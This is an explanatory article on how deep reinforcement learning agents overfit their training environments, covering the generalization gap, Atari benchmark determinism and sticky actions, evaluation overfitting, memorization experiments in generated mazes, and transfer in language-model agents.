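# Overfitting of deep reinforcement learning agents to their training environments

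## Overfitting in reinforcement learning and the generalization gap

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent might steer a character through a video game, move a robot arm or find its way out of a maze. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network with many layers to choose the actions, often from screen pixels alone. An agent overfits when it does well in the particular games, mazes or simulator settings it trained in by relying on details peculiar to them, and so does badly in new ones of the same kind. Researchers measure overfitting by the generalization gap, which is the agent's score in its training environments minus its score in environments kept out of training.

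### How an agent learns

The agent and its environment take turns. At each time step the agent receives the state of the environment, or an observation that shows part of it, and picks an action. The environment changes in response and returns a number, the reward. In a maze the state is the layout plus the agent's position, the actions are the four directions, and the reward might be 10 for reaching the exit and −1 for every move. One run from start to finish is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return from time $t$ onwards as

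$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 at the start and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so discounting favours short routes. Agents usually train on discounted rewards. Test scores mostly leave the discount out and add up the rewards of a whole episode, and the word "return" has that plain meaning from here on.

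A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy. The Q function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. If the expected return is 6 at the entrance of a maze and 8 after turning left there, then turning left has an advantage of 2.

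The agent has to estimate these quantities from experience, and the main algorithms differ in which ones they estimate. The Deep Q-Network, or DQN, learns only the Q function. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on seven Atari 2600 games, where it beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three. Each update moves the network's estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the reward received plus the network's discounted estimate of the value of the best next action. To play, DQN takes the action with the highest estimate. In training it also took random actions to explore, at first every time and later one time in ten.

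An actor-critic agent learns a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic). It plays for a while, uses the critic to work out which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those actions more probable. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is the actor-critic algorithm behind most experiments on overfitting, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) counts it among the most widely used algorithms in the field. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience and making several passes of updates over that batch. Repeated passes over the same data can wreck a policy, so Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limited how far each batch can push it. They took the ratio $\rho$ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximized the average of

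$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ around 0.2. Once a good action has become 1.2 times as probable as before, the objective offers no further gain for raising it. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that the untrained policy scored 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without any limit −0.39.

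### Levels and the gap

A level is one fixed instance of an environment, such as one maze layout. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the character starts at the far left and has to reach a single coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A generator creates each level from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. There are $2^{32}$ seeds, about 4.3 billion, and drawing one at random samples from a distribution of levels. The generator picks one of three difficulties with equal probability, then chooses the number and size of the sections and the frequency of obstacles to match.

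Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe this more generally in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a contextual Markov decision process. Each episode has a context that stays the same throughout and determines everything about the task except the available actions. For a generated game the context is the seed, and for a robot it could be the friction of the floor.

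With a generator, a clean test is easy to set up. The experimenter draws some seeds for training and keeps others back; levels from the second group are held-out levels. The test is zero-shot if the agent meets them with no further training. That condition needs stating, because an earlier benchmark, based on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, let agents train for up to a million more steps at test time, and a score obtained that way also reflects how fast the agent adapts. Let $R(\pi, \ell)$ be the mean return of policy $\pi$ on level $\ell$. With $N$ training levels $\ell_i$ and $M$ held-out levels $\ell'_j$ from the same generator, the generalization gap is

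$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi, \ell_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} R(\pi, \ell'_j)$$

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, gave essentially this definition and used 100 test seeds in all their experiments. The held-out average is a fair estimate of how the agent would do across all the levels the generator can produce, but the training average is not, because the agent has adapted to the training levels.

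The generalization gap is still in use, and Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, calls it "the field's headline transfer metric". The standard protocol on Procgen, a suite of generated games that became the usual benchmark, is to train an agent on 200 levels of a game. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still follows this protocol, using seeds 0 to 199 for training and unlimited seeds from 200 upwards for testing.

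### Two agents in five mazes

An invented example shows what the generalization gap measures. A generator builds small mazes, and the agent sees each whole maze from above. Each move gives a reward of −1, including a move into a wall, which leaves the agent in place. Reaching the exit gives +10. The episode ends at the exit or after ten moves, so an agent that exits in four moves gets a total reward of 6, and one that never exits gets −10. Two agents train on the same five mazes until neither improves any more.

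The first agent stores routes. It recognizes each training maze by some detail, such as the pattern of walls in one corner, and makes the moves that worked there. In an unfamiliar maze, it follows the route for the training maze that looks most similar, and when the route runs out it repeats the last move. The second agent has learned the rule of stepping to the neighbouring open cell with the shortest path to the exit. The experimenter then tests both agents on five held-out mazes.

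| Maze | Shortest route (moves) | Return of the route-storing agent | Return of the rule-following agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Training 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Training 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Training 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Training 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| **Training mean** | 4 | **6** | **6** |
| Held-out 1 | 4 | −10 | 6 |
| Held-out 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Held-out 3 | 5 | −10 | 5 |
| Held-out 4 | 4 | −10 | 6 |
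| Held-out 5 | 5 | −10 | 5 |
| **Held-out mean** | 4.2 | **−6.6** | **5.8** |

The two agents score the same on the training mazes, since both take the shortest route every time. The route-storing agent has a generalization gap of 12.6, and the rule-following agent has a gap of 0.2. The route-storing agent escapes one held-out maze because a stored route happens to fit it. The rule-following agent's gap comes from the held-out mazes needing slightly longer routes on average, not from overfitting. Chance effects like these shrink as the number of levels grows, which is a good reason to test on a hundred levels rather than five.

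An agent that moves at random might earn −8 on both sets of mazes. Its gap would be 0, the smallest of all, and it has learned nothing. Kirk and colleagues raise this objection to the gap and recommend judging agents mainly by their return on test levels, with the gap as an extra figure. (Keshari's proposal is to measure the random agent on both sets every time.)

Trained networks usually fall somewhere between the two invented agents. The CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels, for instance, solved about 99% of those levels and 67% of new ones, so some of what they learned carried over.

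### Failures that look alike

A poor score on new levels does not by itself show that an agent has overfitted, because the agent may never have learned the task. In that case its return on the training levels is also poor, and the gap is small. Cobbe and colleagues found an example in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version of CoinRun with many coins scattered over a larger level. After two billion steps of training on an unlimited supply of levels, their agents scored about 16 on both training and test levels. Training converged only after roughly six billion steps, at a score of about 20. The agents needed more training, and extra levels could not have helped because the supply was already unlimited.

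Overfitting in the sense of the gap instead means that the return is high on the training levels and much lower on new levels from the same generator. The route-storing agent overfits in this way. More training on its five mazes would not help, but training on thousands of mazes might well force it to find a rule, since storing that many routes is harder.

An agent may also meet levels that its training generator could never have produced. The rule-following agent has a generalization gap near zero, but its network may still fail if the exit is blue when it was always red in training, or if the maze is four times as wide. Training on more seeds from the same generator would not prepare it for either change. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau call generalization to new levels from the same generator "within-task" and generalization beyond it "out-of-task". *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot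 generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) calls the levels themselves "in-context" and "out-of-context". A robot that trains in a simulator and then works in a real building always faces out-of-context levels.

Whether two levels come from the same distribution depends on the generator, not on how similar they look. Easy and hard CoinRun levels, for example, look very different but come from one distribution. If an agent trains only on easy levels and is tested on hard ones, the drop in return reflects both overfitting and the change in difficulty. Testing on held-out easy levels as well separates the two effects. The drop from the training levels to the held-out easy levels comes from overfitting to the particular levels, and the further drop on hard levels from the change in difficulty.

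Murphy distinguishes generalizing to new levels from generalizing across states within a known level, a distinction that older work on reinforcement learning took for granted. An agent generalizes across states when it copes with an unfamiliar state in a level it knows, for example after a slip takes it down a corridor it never tried. It may do this well in every training maze and still fail in a new one.

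### How this differs from supervised learning

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples paired with the right answer, such as labeled photographs. The training set is fixed in advance, and researchers usually assume that each example is drawn independently from the same source. They routinely test on held-out data. Reinforcement learning borrows the generalization gap from supervised learning but reverses the sign, because a classifier tries to minimize error while an agent tries to maximize return.

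A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data by playing. When Mnih and colleagues introduced DQN, they pointed out that successive frames are therefore nearly identical and that the data change whenever the agent's behaviour does. For example, an agent that prefers to move left sees mostly the left-hand side of the game, and if it comes to prefer moving right, it sees mostly the right-hand side.

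Agents accumulate frames far faster than they encounter new levels, which matters for overfitting. The CoinRun agents trained for 256 million steps. OpenAI's web article *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* reports that an episode took about 100 steps on average, so training ran to roughly 2.5 million episodes. An agent with 100 training levels therefore replayed each of them about 25,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels replayed each about 160 times. The article's own figure, "thousands to millions of times", is too high for that step count. By the standards of supervised learning, 256 million frames is an enormous data set, but the first agent's frames came from only 100 of the levels the generator can produce.

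Agents can overfit even when they train on a very large number of frames. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) found that agents memorized large numbers of training mazes, even when the rewards in them were random. They had considered that there might be too much data to memorize, because the networks in deep reinforcement learning tend to be smaller than those in supervised learning and the number of distinct states they see can be much larger. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau explained that memorization is easy because a simulator is a deterministic program and noise enters it only through the seed. With the seed fixed, an agent that trains long enough encounters all the noise there is.

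The other difference is that an agent has to keep acting in the situation its mistake created, whereas a classifier that mislabels a photograph moves on to the next one. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, isolated this effect by turning image classification into a game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. A right guess ends the episode, and a wrong one gives a reward of −1 and leads to another guess at the same picture. On the training pictures the best policy is to name the right label at once, and DQN learned to do so. When it misjudged a new picture, it repeated the same wrong label at every step and its return kept falling. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with two alternatives, one that guessed at random after a first error and one that tried the labels in order of confidence. All three had the same return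 in training, but both alternatives did better on new pictures. The test return depended on what each agent did after a wrong guess, and an agent that has mastered its training pictures no longer makes wrong guesses during training.

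## Scoring agents on the environment they trained in

The Arcade Learning Environment, the best-known deep reinforcement learning benchmark of the 2010s, scored agents in the environment they had trained in, where overfitting does not show. It lets a program play games written for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The agent sees the screen, picks one of 18 joystick actions and receives the points it scores as reward. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2013, *The Arcade Learning Environment*) wanted it to measure general competence, the ability of one program to learn to play dozens of games without being told anything about any particular one. They trained an agent on a game for a fixed number of episodes, switched learning off, and averaged its score over further episodes of the same game.

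Later researchers varied the protocol. Mnih and colleagues (2015) tested DQN at intervals during training and reported the score of the best policy they found. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the best of many noisy measurements is too high on average, and that reporting it hides agents that learn a good policy and then lose it. They proposed dropping the separate evaluation and reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, which measures learning better. But under all of these protocols the agent plays the game it trained on, and in the original software every episode also began from the same state.

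### The Brute

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and the emulator is deterministic in almost all of its games, so the same actions from the same starting state always lead to the same result. An open-loop policy, which plays a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the screen, will therefore earn a high score every time if it earns one once.

Some of Machado's co-authors built an algorithm called the Brute to exploit this. It builds a tree of everything it has tried, in which each node is a history of the actions taken since the start of the episode and the screens that followed them. An action taken after a given history always has the same outcome, so the Brute only needs to try it once. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best route so far. It then replays that route, occasionally taking a random action to look for one that scores higher,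 and switches if it finds one.

The Brute records the screens, but they don't affect its choices, because in a deterministic game the actions alone determine what the screen will show. It treats two action sequences as unrelated even if they lead to nearly identical screens, so what it learns about dodging a missile at one moment doesn't help it a second later. Yet in a 2015 comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

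Machado and colleagues ran the Brute again on five games under their own protocol, against DQN and a simpler agent that computes action values as a weighted sum of hand-designed screen features. The Brute won two of the five, *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*, and scored about twice as much as either rival on *Space Invaders*. It failed almost completely at *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, probably because its search rarely strays from its best route and so seldom finds a complete crossing. Its results still undermine the benchmark, because a method that cannot play from an unfamiliar screen could rank near the top.

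Neural networks could exploit determinism too. Machado and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone on 61 games, using networks designed by an evolutionary algorithm. Networks evolved in the deterministic emulator did better there than networks evolved with some randomness, but significantly worse when the games included mild randomness.

### Adding randomness

Researchers responded by making the games less predictable, and different groups did it differently.

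| Fix | What changes | What it catches | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random no-op starts | The agent does nothing for a random number of frames, from 0 to $k$, when the episode begins | One stored sequence played from the first frame | The game is deterministic after the start |
| Human starts | The episode begins from a state taken from a person's play | Sequences that work only from the opening | The same, and the researcher has to choose the states |
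| Random frame skips | Each chosen action lasts a random number of frames | Sequences that depend on exact timing, at any point in the episode | The agent cannot react while an action is running |
| Sticky actions | The emulator sometimes repeats the previous action | Any long fixed sequence, at any point in the episode | Reactions learned for one game may still fail elsewhere |

Changing the start interferes least with the agent, which keeps full control of its actions, but it does little to prevent memorization. If $k$ is 30, there are 31 possible openings, and an algorithm like the Brute can store an action sequence for each and identify the right one from the first screens. In *Freeway* the initial no-ops have no effect. Human starts put the agent in much more varied situations, but they make scores hard to compare. For example, an agent that takes over late in a game of *Pong* cannot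 reach the 21 points that a full game is worth.

Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions for both training and testing. Let $a_t$ be the action that the agent chooses for frame $t$ and $A_t$ the action that the emulator executes. Then

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

where the repeat probability $\varsigma$ is 0.25. If the agent keeps asking for a new action, the old one continues for exactly $k$ more frames with probability $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$. (Machado and colleagues print the two factors the other way round.) Three times in four there is no delay, and the average delay is a third of a frame. An agent that watches the screen can easily absorb that. A stored sequence cannot, because a sequence with 20 changes of action runs exactly as planned in only about one play in 300.

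They preferred repeating the agent's previous action to replacing its chosen action with a random one, which can be fatal in a game like *Q\*bert*, where one wrong hop sends the character off the edge of a pyramid. A repeated action is at least one the agent chose a moment before, and the agent can allow for it by choosing no movement shortly before landing.

The following scores are averages over the last 100 training episodes after 50 million frames, first in the deterministic emulator and then with sticky actions.

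| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky | Linear agent | Linear agent, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 4,173 | 3,411 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 2,098 | 1,851 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 31.8 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 1,340 | 1,204 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 723 | 583 |

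The Brute lost 96% of its score in *Asterix* and 90% in *Space Invaders*. DQN never lost more than 11%, and the linear agent lost at most 19%. DQN was therefore using the screen, which its scores in the deterministic games could not have shown. Across all 60 games, Machado and colleagues found that both learning agents scored below previously published results in only three: *Breakout*, *Gopher* and *Pong*.

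An agent that passes this test responds to what it sees, but it may still respond correctly only to situations from its training levels. Zhang and colleagues found that adding randomness does not reliably reveal when neural agents have memorized their training levels.

Not everyone agreed that the randomness belongs in training. The algorithm Go-Explore set a record on the notoriously hard *Montezuma's Revenge* by training without it, and its developers argued for keeping both benchmarks that include randomness in training and benchmarks that don't.

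### Overfitting by the designer

Randomness in the game does not stop a researcher from fitting an algorithm to the test environment. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues described this problem in 2011, before deep networks entered the field, in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. They use the term "target distribution" for the range of conditions that an experiment is supposed to represent. Evaluation overfitting occurs when an algorithm does well in the experiment but not across that range.

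"Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning" (Whiteson et al., 2011) distinguishes two forms of overfitting. In data overfitting, a learned function, such as a policy, fits its training data too closely. In environment overfitting, the learning algorithm itself is fitted too closely to the environment. A researcher with a simulator can try any number of learning rates, starting values and ways of encoding the state, and each trial brings the algorithm closer to that one environment. The paper's extreme example is Mountain Car, a familiar toy problem, where an "algorithm" that starts with the best policy and learns nothing outscores every algorithm that learns. Real cases are milder and mostly unintentional. The paper proposes drawing a new environment from a distribution for each test, as a competition of the time did with a simulated helicopter that had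 to hover in an unknown wind.

Reinforcement learning agents can overfit even when a simulator supplies fresh data for every evaluation. New episodes of a deterministic game repeat the old ones, and the memorized mazes show that policies can also overfit to a set of levels. Whiteson and colleagues thought the supply of fresh data made data overfitting a minor worry in reinforcement learning, but this part of their argument has not held up well.

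The original Arcade protocol included a safeguard against environment overfitting. Bellemare and colleagues chose hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, on five games and then ran the finished algorithm on 50 others. Machado and colleagues found that some later researchers had instead chosen hyperparameters using the whole suite, and that others had optimized them separately for each game.

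Even careful work departed from the original split. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, tuned one setting of their agent on five games, only one of which was among the original five, and their summary scores covered all the games, including the ones used for tuning. Splitting the games also guards only against overfitting the algorithm, because a new agent is still trained and scored on each of the 50 test games.

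Toromanoff and colleagues mainly examined the claim that agents had become superhuman at Atari. The usual scale sets a random player at 0% and a human reference player at 100%. Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200% on that scale, but the reference player was close to a beginner. Human world records, which exist for 58 of the 61 games, have a median of 4,400% on the same scale. When Toromanoff and colleagues set the world record at 100% instead, Rainbow's published scores fell to a median of 4.20% and were above the record in two games.

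They then retrained Rainbow under the stricter protocol, with sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no signal when the agent loses a life. The median fell 1.59 points to 2.61%, with one game above the record. Rainbow's lead over DQN under matched conditions was only slightly larger, at 1.8 points, so a change of protocol could be mistaken for several years of progress. Because all three settings changed at once, it is unclear how much of the loss came from sticky actions. The time limit also affects scores. In *Atlantis* a good agent never dies, so it scores about six times as much with a 30-minute cap as with a five-minute cap.

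Claims of "superhuman" performance therefore relied on a weak human baseline and a lenient evaluation protocol. Even an agent that beat the world records would have done so only in the game it trained on.

### Is a training score a legitimate test?

Defenders of this practice can make a serious argument that a benchmark paper compares learning algorithms. A policy for *Space Invaders* is a by-product, like the line that a regression method fits to one data set, and nobody plans to use it. If one algorithm with one group of settings learns dozens of very different games from scratch, including games its designers never tuned it on, it is general in the sense that matters for a learning algorithm. On this view, there is no need to test the *Space Invaders* policy on unfamiliar levels, because nobody claimed that it could play them.

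Advocates of continual learning go further and reject a separate test altogether, because they think an agent should keep improving as it gathers experience. Machado and colleagues use this argument to defend averaging scores over the last 100 training episodes. Under this measure, an agent has to perform well while it learns, and its score drops if its policy collapses. In *Centipede*, the linear agent reached a high score early and then declined, which reporting only its best policy would have hidden.

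Sometimes the goal is a single fixed task. Someone who needs a program to play chess doesn't need it to play draughts too. Whiteson and colleagues say an algorithm is fitting when it specializes in its target distribution at the expense of performance outside it, and they regard fitting as always desirable. They also think results from a single environment can be meaningful if designers make a good-faith effort not to exploit it.

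The Brute is the critics' best answer to the first of these arguments. It is a learning algorithm that needs no information about any particular game and learns each one from scratch. It was among the best in the world by the standard the defenders propose, so that standard cannot have been measuring the ability to learn to play. Sticky actions rule out the Brute, but some other algorithm could still rank high because it is good at memorizing situations.

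On continual learning, Zhang and colleagues observe that agents in game tournaments and robotics usually face new situations after training ends, whatever the formal theory assumes. It is also odd to call an Atari agent a continual learner when it plays the same opening thousands of times. The last 100 training episodes test it on situations it already knows very well.

Whiteson and colleagues also address the case where the target is a single fixed environment. They argue that nothing is then uncertain, so a planning method could replace learning. That goes a little too far, since many single tasks are too large to plan through exactly or have physics that nobody has written down. Their stronger point is that hardly anyone cares about Mountain Car for its own sake. Readers take a result there as evidence about a wider class of problems, and one environment is only a single sample from that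 class.

The defence does support the limited conclusion that one algorithm learns a certain game faster or more stably than another, provided the game is random enough that replaying a stored sequence of actions fails. But it doesn't help someone tell whether a trained agent has overfitted, since the two agents in the five mazes had identical training scores.

### Training scores in recent work

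Atari remained a popular testbed despite these criticisms. *OCAtari* (2023), which adds object detection to the games, described the Arcade Learning Environment as the most-used evaluation framework for deep reinforcement learning. An Atari score in a newer paper should count as a training score unless the researchers say that they changed the game for the test. To compare it with another score, a reader needs to know the repeat probability, the time limit, and whether it is an average over the final episodes or the score of the best policy found during training.

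Researchers have since scored language-model agents the same way. These agents carry out tasks such as shopping on a website by reading text and writing commands. Researchers take an already trained language model and train it further with rewards. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, note that most evaluations of such agents train and test in the same environment, sometimes on the same tasks. To find out what this misses, they trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on one of five text environments at a time and tested each on all five. The training method has the model attempt each task eight times and makes the actions in the better attempts more probable. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points.

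| Training environment | 3B model, same environment | 3B model, average of the other four | 7B model, same environment | 7B model, average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items from *Minecraft*) | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
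| ALFWorld (household chores) | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (a simple grid world) | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Averaged over the rows, the smaller model gained about 51 points in its training environment and 3.3 in the others, while the larger model gained about 41 and 3.4. In the worst case, training the larger model on BabyAI lowered its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues traced this drop to the list of available actions that BabyAI gives at every step. The model came to depend on the list and chose invalid actions in environments without one.

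These figures measure out-of-task generalization, because moving from grid worlds to shopping changes the commands, the text and the background knowledge. They are not comparable to the gap on new mazes from one generator. The agents generalized well within one environment. Training only on the easier WebShop tasks raised the 7B model's score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on all five environments, mixed together or one after another, also gave good results across the set.

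Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training in one environment lowered success in others. They used a model with 8 billion parameters and four environments, and tested it on new tasks even in the environment it had trained in. In their main comparison, success there rose by 20 to 61 points, while all twelve success rates in the other environments fell by 2 to 8 points. The two studies found opposite effects for the same pair of environments. Training on ALFWorld raised WebShop scores for both of Xi's models and lowered them for Liu's. Liu's starting models had already practised WebShop, so their scores may have had more room to fall. Both studies used small models from 2024, and the size of the effect could differ in much stronger ones.

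Liu and colleagues recovered part of the loss by adding irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent read during training. They also compared agents that wrote out their reasoning before each action with agents that gave only the action. In one pair trained on ALFWorld, the agent without written reasoning had a higher success rate on ALFWorld, 77% against 73%, but a much lower one on WebShop, 0.8% against 15.2%. A developer who looked only at ALFWorld scores would have chosen the agent that generalised worse. In most of the other comparisons, agents that wrote out their reasoning also did better outside their training environment. The main exception was an agent trained on WebShop, which did slightly better elsewhere without written reasoning.

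## Holding out levels: the random maze experiments

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues generated the mazes for their 2018 experiments themselves, so they could control things that most benchmarks leave fixed. They chose how many levels the agents trained on, held out other levels for testing, and could remove the rule the agents were supposed to learn.

### The mazes and the protocol

Each maze is a grid seen from above, with five objects in random places. Two diamonds give a reward of 1 each, a bomb and a lightning bolt give −1 each, and a key gives 0.1 and ends the episode. At every step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays still. Moving has no penalty, but walking into a wall gives −0.01, and an agent that hasn't taken the key after 200 steps loses 1. The highest possible return is therefore 2.1, for collecting both diamonds, avoiding the bomb and lightning bolt, and taking the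 key. An untrained agent moving at random usually runs out of time and ends with a negative return.

The mazes come in three versions. BASIC is an empty room of 9 by 9 squares. BLOCKS is a 13 by 13 room with eight single-square obstacles. TUNNEL is the same size but has internal walls that form long corridors, which makes it the hardest to navigate. The agent receives one grid for the walls, one for each object and one for its own position, so it doesn't have to learn what a diamond looks like.

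An agent has little to memorize in a single BASIC maze. It can stand on at most 81 squares, and each of the four collectible objects is either still there or gone, so there are at most 81 × 16 = 1,296 situations. Ten levels contain at most about 13,000 situations, and 10,000 levels at most about 13 million.

Zhang and colleagues trained their agents with A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic), an algorithm in which several workers play separate copies of the game and update one shared network. They used four training workers and added a fifth that played only held-out levels. This test worker ran the current policy but sent back no gradients, the values used to adjust the network's weights, so the held-out levels did not influence training. This let them track training and test scores side by side throughout training.

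Many later experiments copied this arrangement. Keshari audited the code of twelve Procgen projects and found that six took their reported test scores from held-out episodes that the agent played during training but didn't learn from. Such a score averages over several successive versions of the policy, so it doesn't measure the performance of the final agent or any other single version.

Some A3C runs fail because of an unlucky random initialization. For each setting, Zhang and colleagues started 20 runs, with networks drawn from a list of designs, and averaged the best three. They ranked the runs by training reward, so the held-out levels did not affect the choice. The averages describe successful runs and don't show how much typical runs vary.

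### Identical training scores

The experiment compared agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels. These are the returns in BASIC mazes for agents with convolutional networks, which are commonly used in image recognition.

| Training levels | Return on training levels | Return on held-out levels | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
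| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

All four groups played their training levels perfectly, but the agents trained on ten levels could barely play a new maze, like the route-storing agent in the five invented mazes. The rule about diamonds and bombs held in all ten levels, so these agents could have learned it there, but they could earn full training reward without it.

The number of training levels agents need to generalize depends on the maze. In TUNNEL mazes, agents needed more than 1,000 before their scores on new levels came close to their scores on training levels. Zhang and colleagues put the number at 100 for BASIC mazes, but their agents trained on 100 levels still lost 0.9 on new mazes, and 1,000 fits their results better. In later experiments on larger mazes, agents needed many more.

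### Making the rewards random

Zhang and colleagues tested how much an agent could memorize if it had to by removing the regularity that lets it learn a general rule. A large gap between training and test performance doesn't show that limit.

They took the idea from image classification. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of the training pictures with random ones, so that a picture of a ship might be labeled "frog". A standard network still learned the assigned label of every training picture. On new pictures it was right 9.8% of the time, about the rate of guessing among the data set's ten classes, whereas the same network trained on true labels was right 86% of the time. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that had perfectly memorized the same random labels gave quite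 different answers to new pictures.

In the mazes, rewards take the place of labels. When the generator builds a level, it flips the sign of each object's reward with probability $p$, so a flipped diamond gives a reward of −1 and a flipped bomb gives +1. The level's seed also determines the flips, so a level has the same rewards every time the agent returns to it. The generator then rescales the rewards to keep the highest possible return at 2.1, and it redraws the signs if every object's reward is negative. The flips don't change the agent's observation, which shows where a diamond is but not whether its reward is positive.

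At $p = 0.5$ a diamond is equally likely to give a positive or a negative reward, so experience with diamonds in one maze is useless in the next. An agent can pick out the good objects only by recognizing the maze and remembering their rewards. In a new maze it can expect to earn roughly zero, for instance by walking straight to the key. A training return well above zero must therefore come from memorization.

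Smaller values of $p$ weaken the rule but don't remove it. An agent that always takes both diamonds and the key earns $2.1(1-2p)$ on average before rescaling, which is 1.26 at $p = 0.2$ and 0.42 at $p = 0.4$. If it earns more than that on its training levels, it does so by remembering the exceptions. The table gives the returns of the convolutional agents in BASIC mazes, first on the training levels and then on held-out levels.

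| Training levels | $p = 0$ | $p = 0.2$ | $p = 0.4$ | $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.8 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 2.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 2.0 / 0.3 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.2 / 0.5 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

With completely random rewards, the agents still scored 2.0 out of 2.1 on 1,000 mazes, so they had memorized nearly all of them. 10,000 mazes exceeded their capacity, and the training return dropped to 1.2. Larger convolutional networks reached 1.6 on the same task, which suggests that the limit depended at least partly on network size.

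In the column for $p = 0.2$, going from 1,000 to 10,000 levels lowered the training return from 2.0 to 1.6 and raised the held-out return from 1.1 to 1.5. With more levels to memorize, the agents could no longer store all the exceptions and fell back on the rule, which also works in new mazes. Judged by training return alone, the extra levels would seem to have made the agents worse.

Held-out returns also improved a little at $p = 0.5$, from −0.6 to −0.1, although those agents had no rule to learn about the objects. They had probably learned to navigate and to finish before the time limit, which helps whatever the objects are worth.

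Bigger networks don't always memorize more. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) used a different memorization test in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. They gave agents only the part of the observation that was specific to each level, so the agents had nothing general to learn. On a simple control problem, a network with 600,000 parameters memorized 30 levels but not 50. A network with 622,000 parameters memorized two levels but not five, and one with 823,000 couldn't memorize even two. The two larger networks contained residual blocks, which are groups of layers whose input is added to their output. Song and colleagues think these blocks discourage memorization. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau also tried randomized rewards, on simulated control tasks.

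### Why added randomness misses memorization

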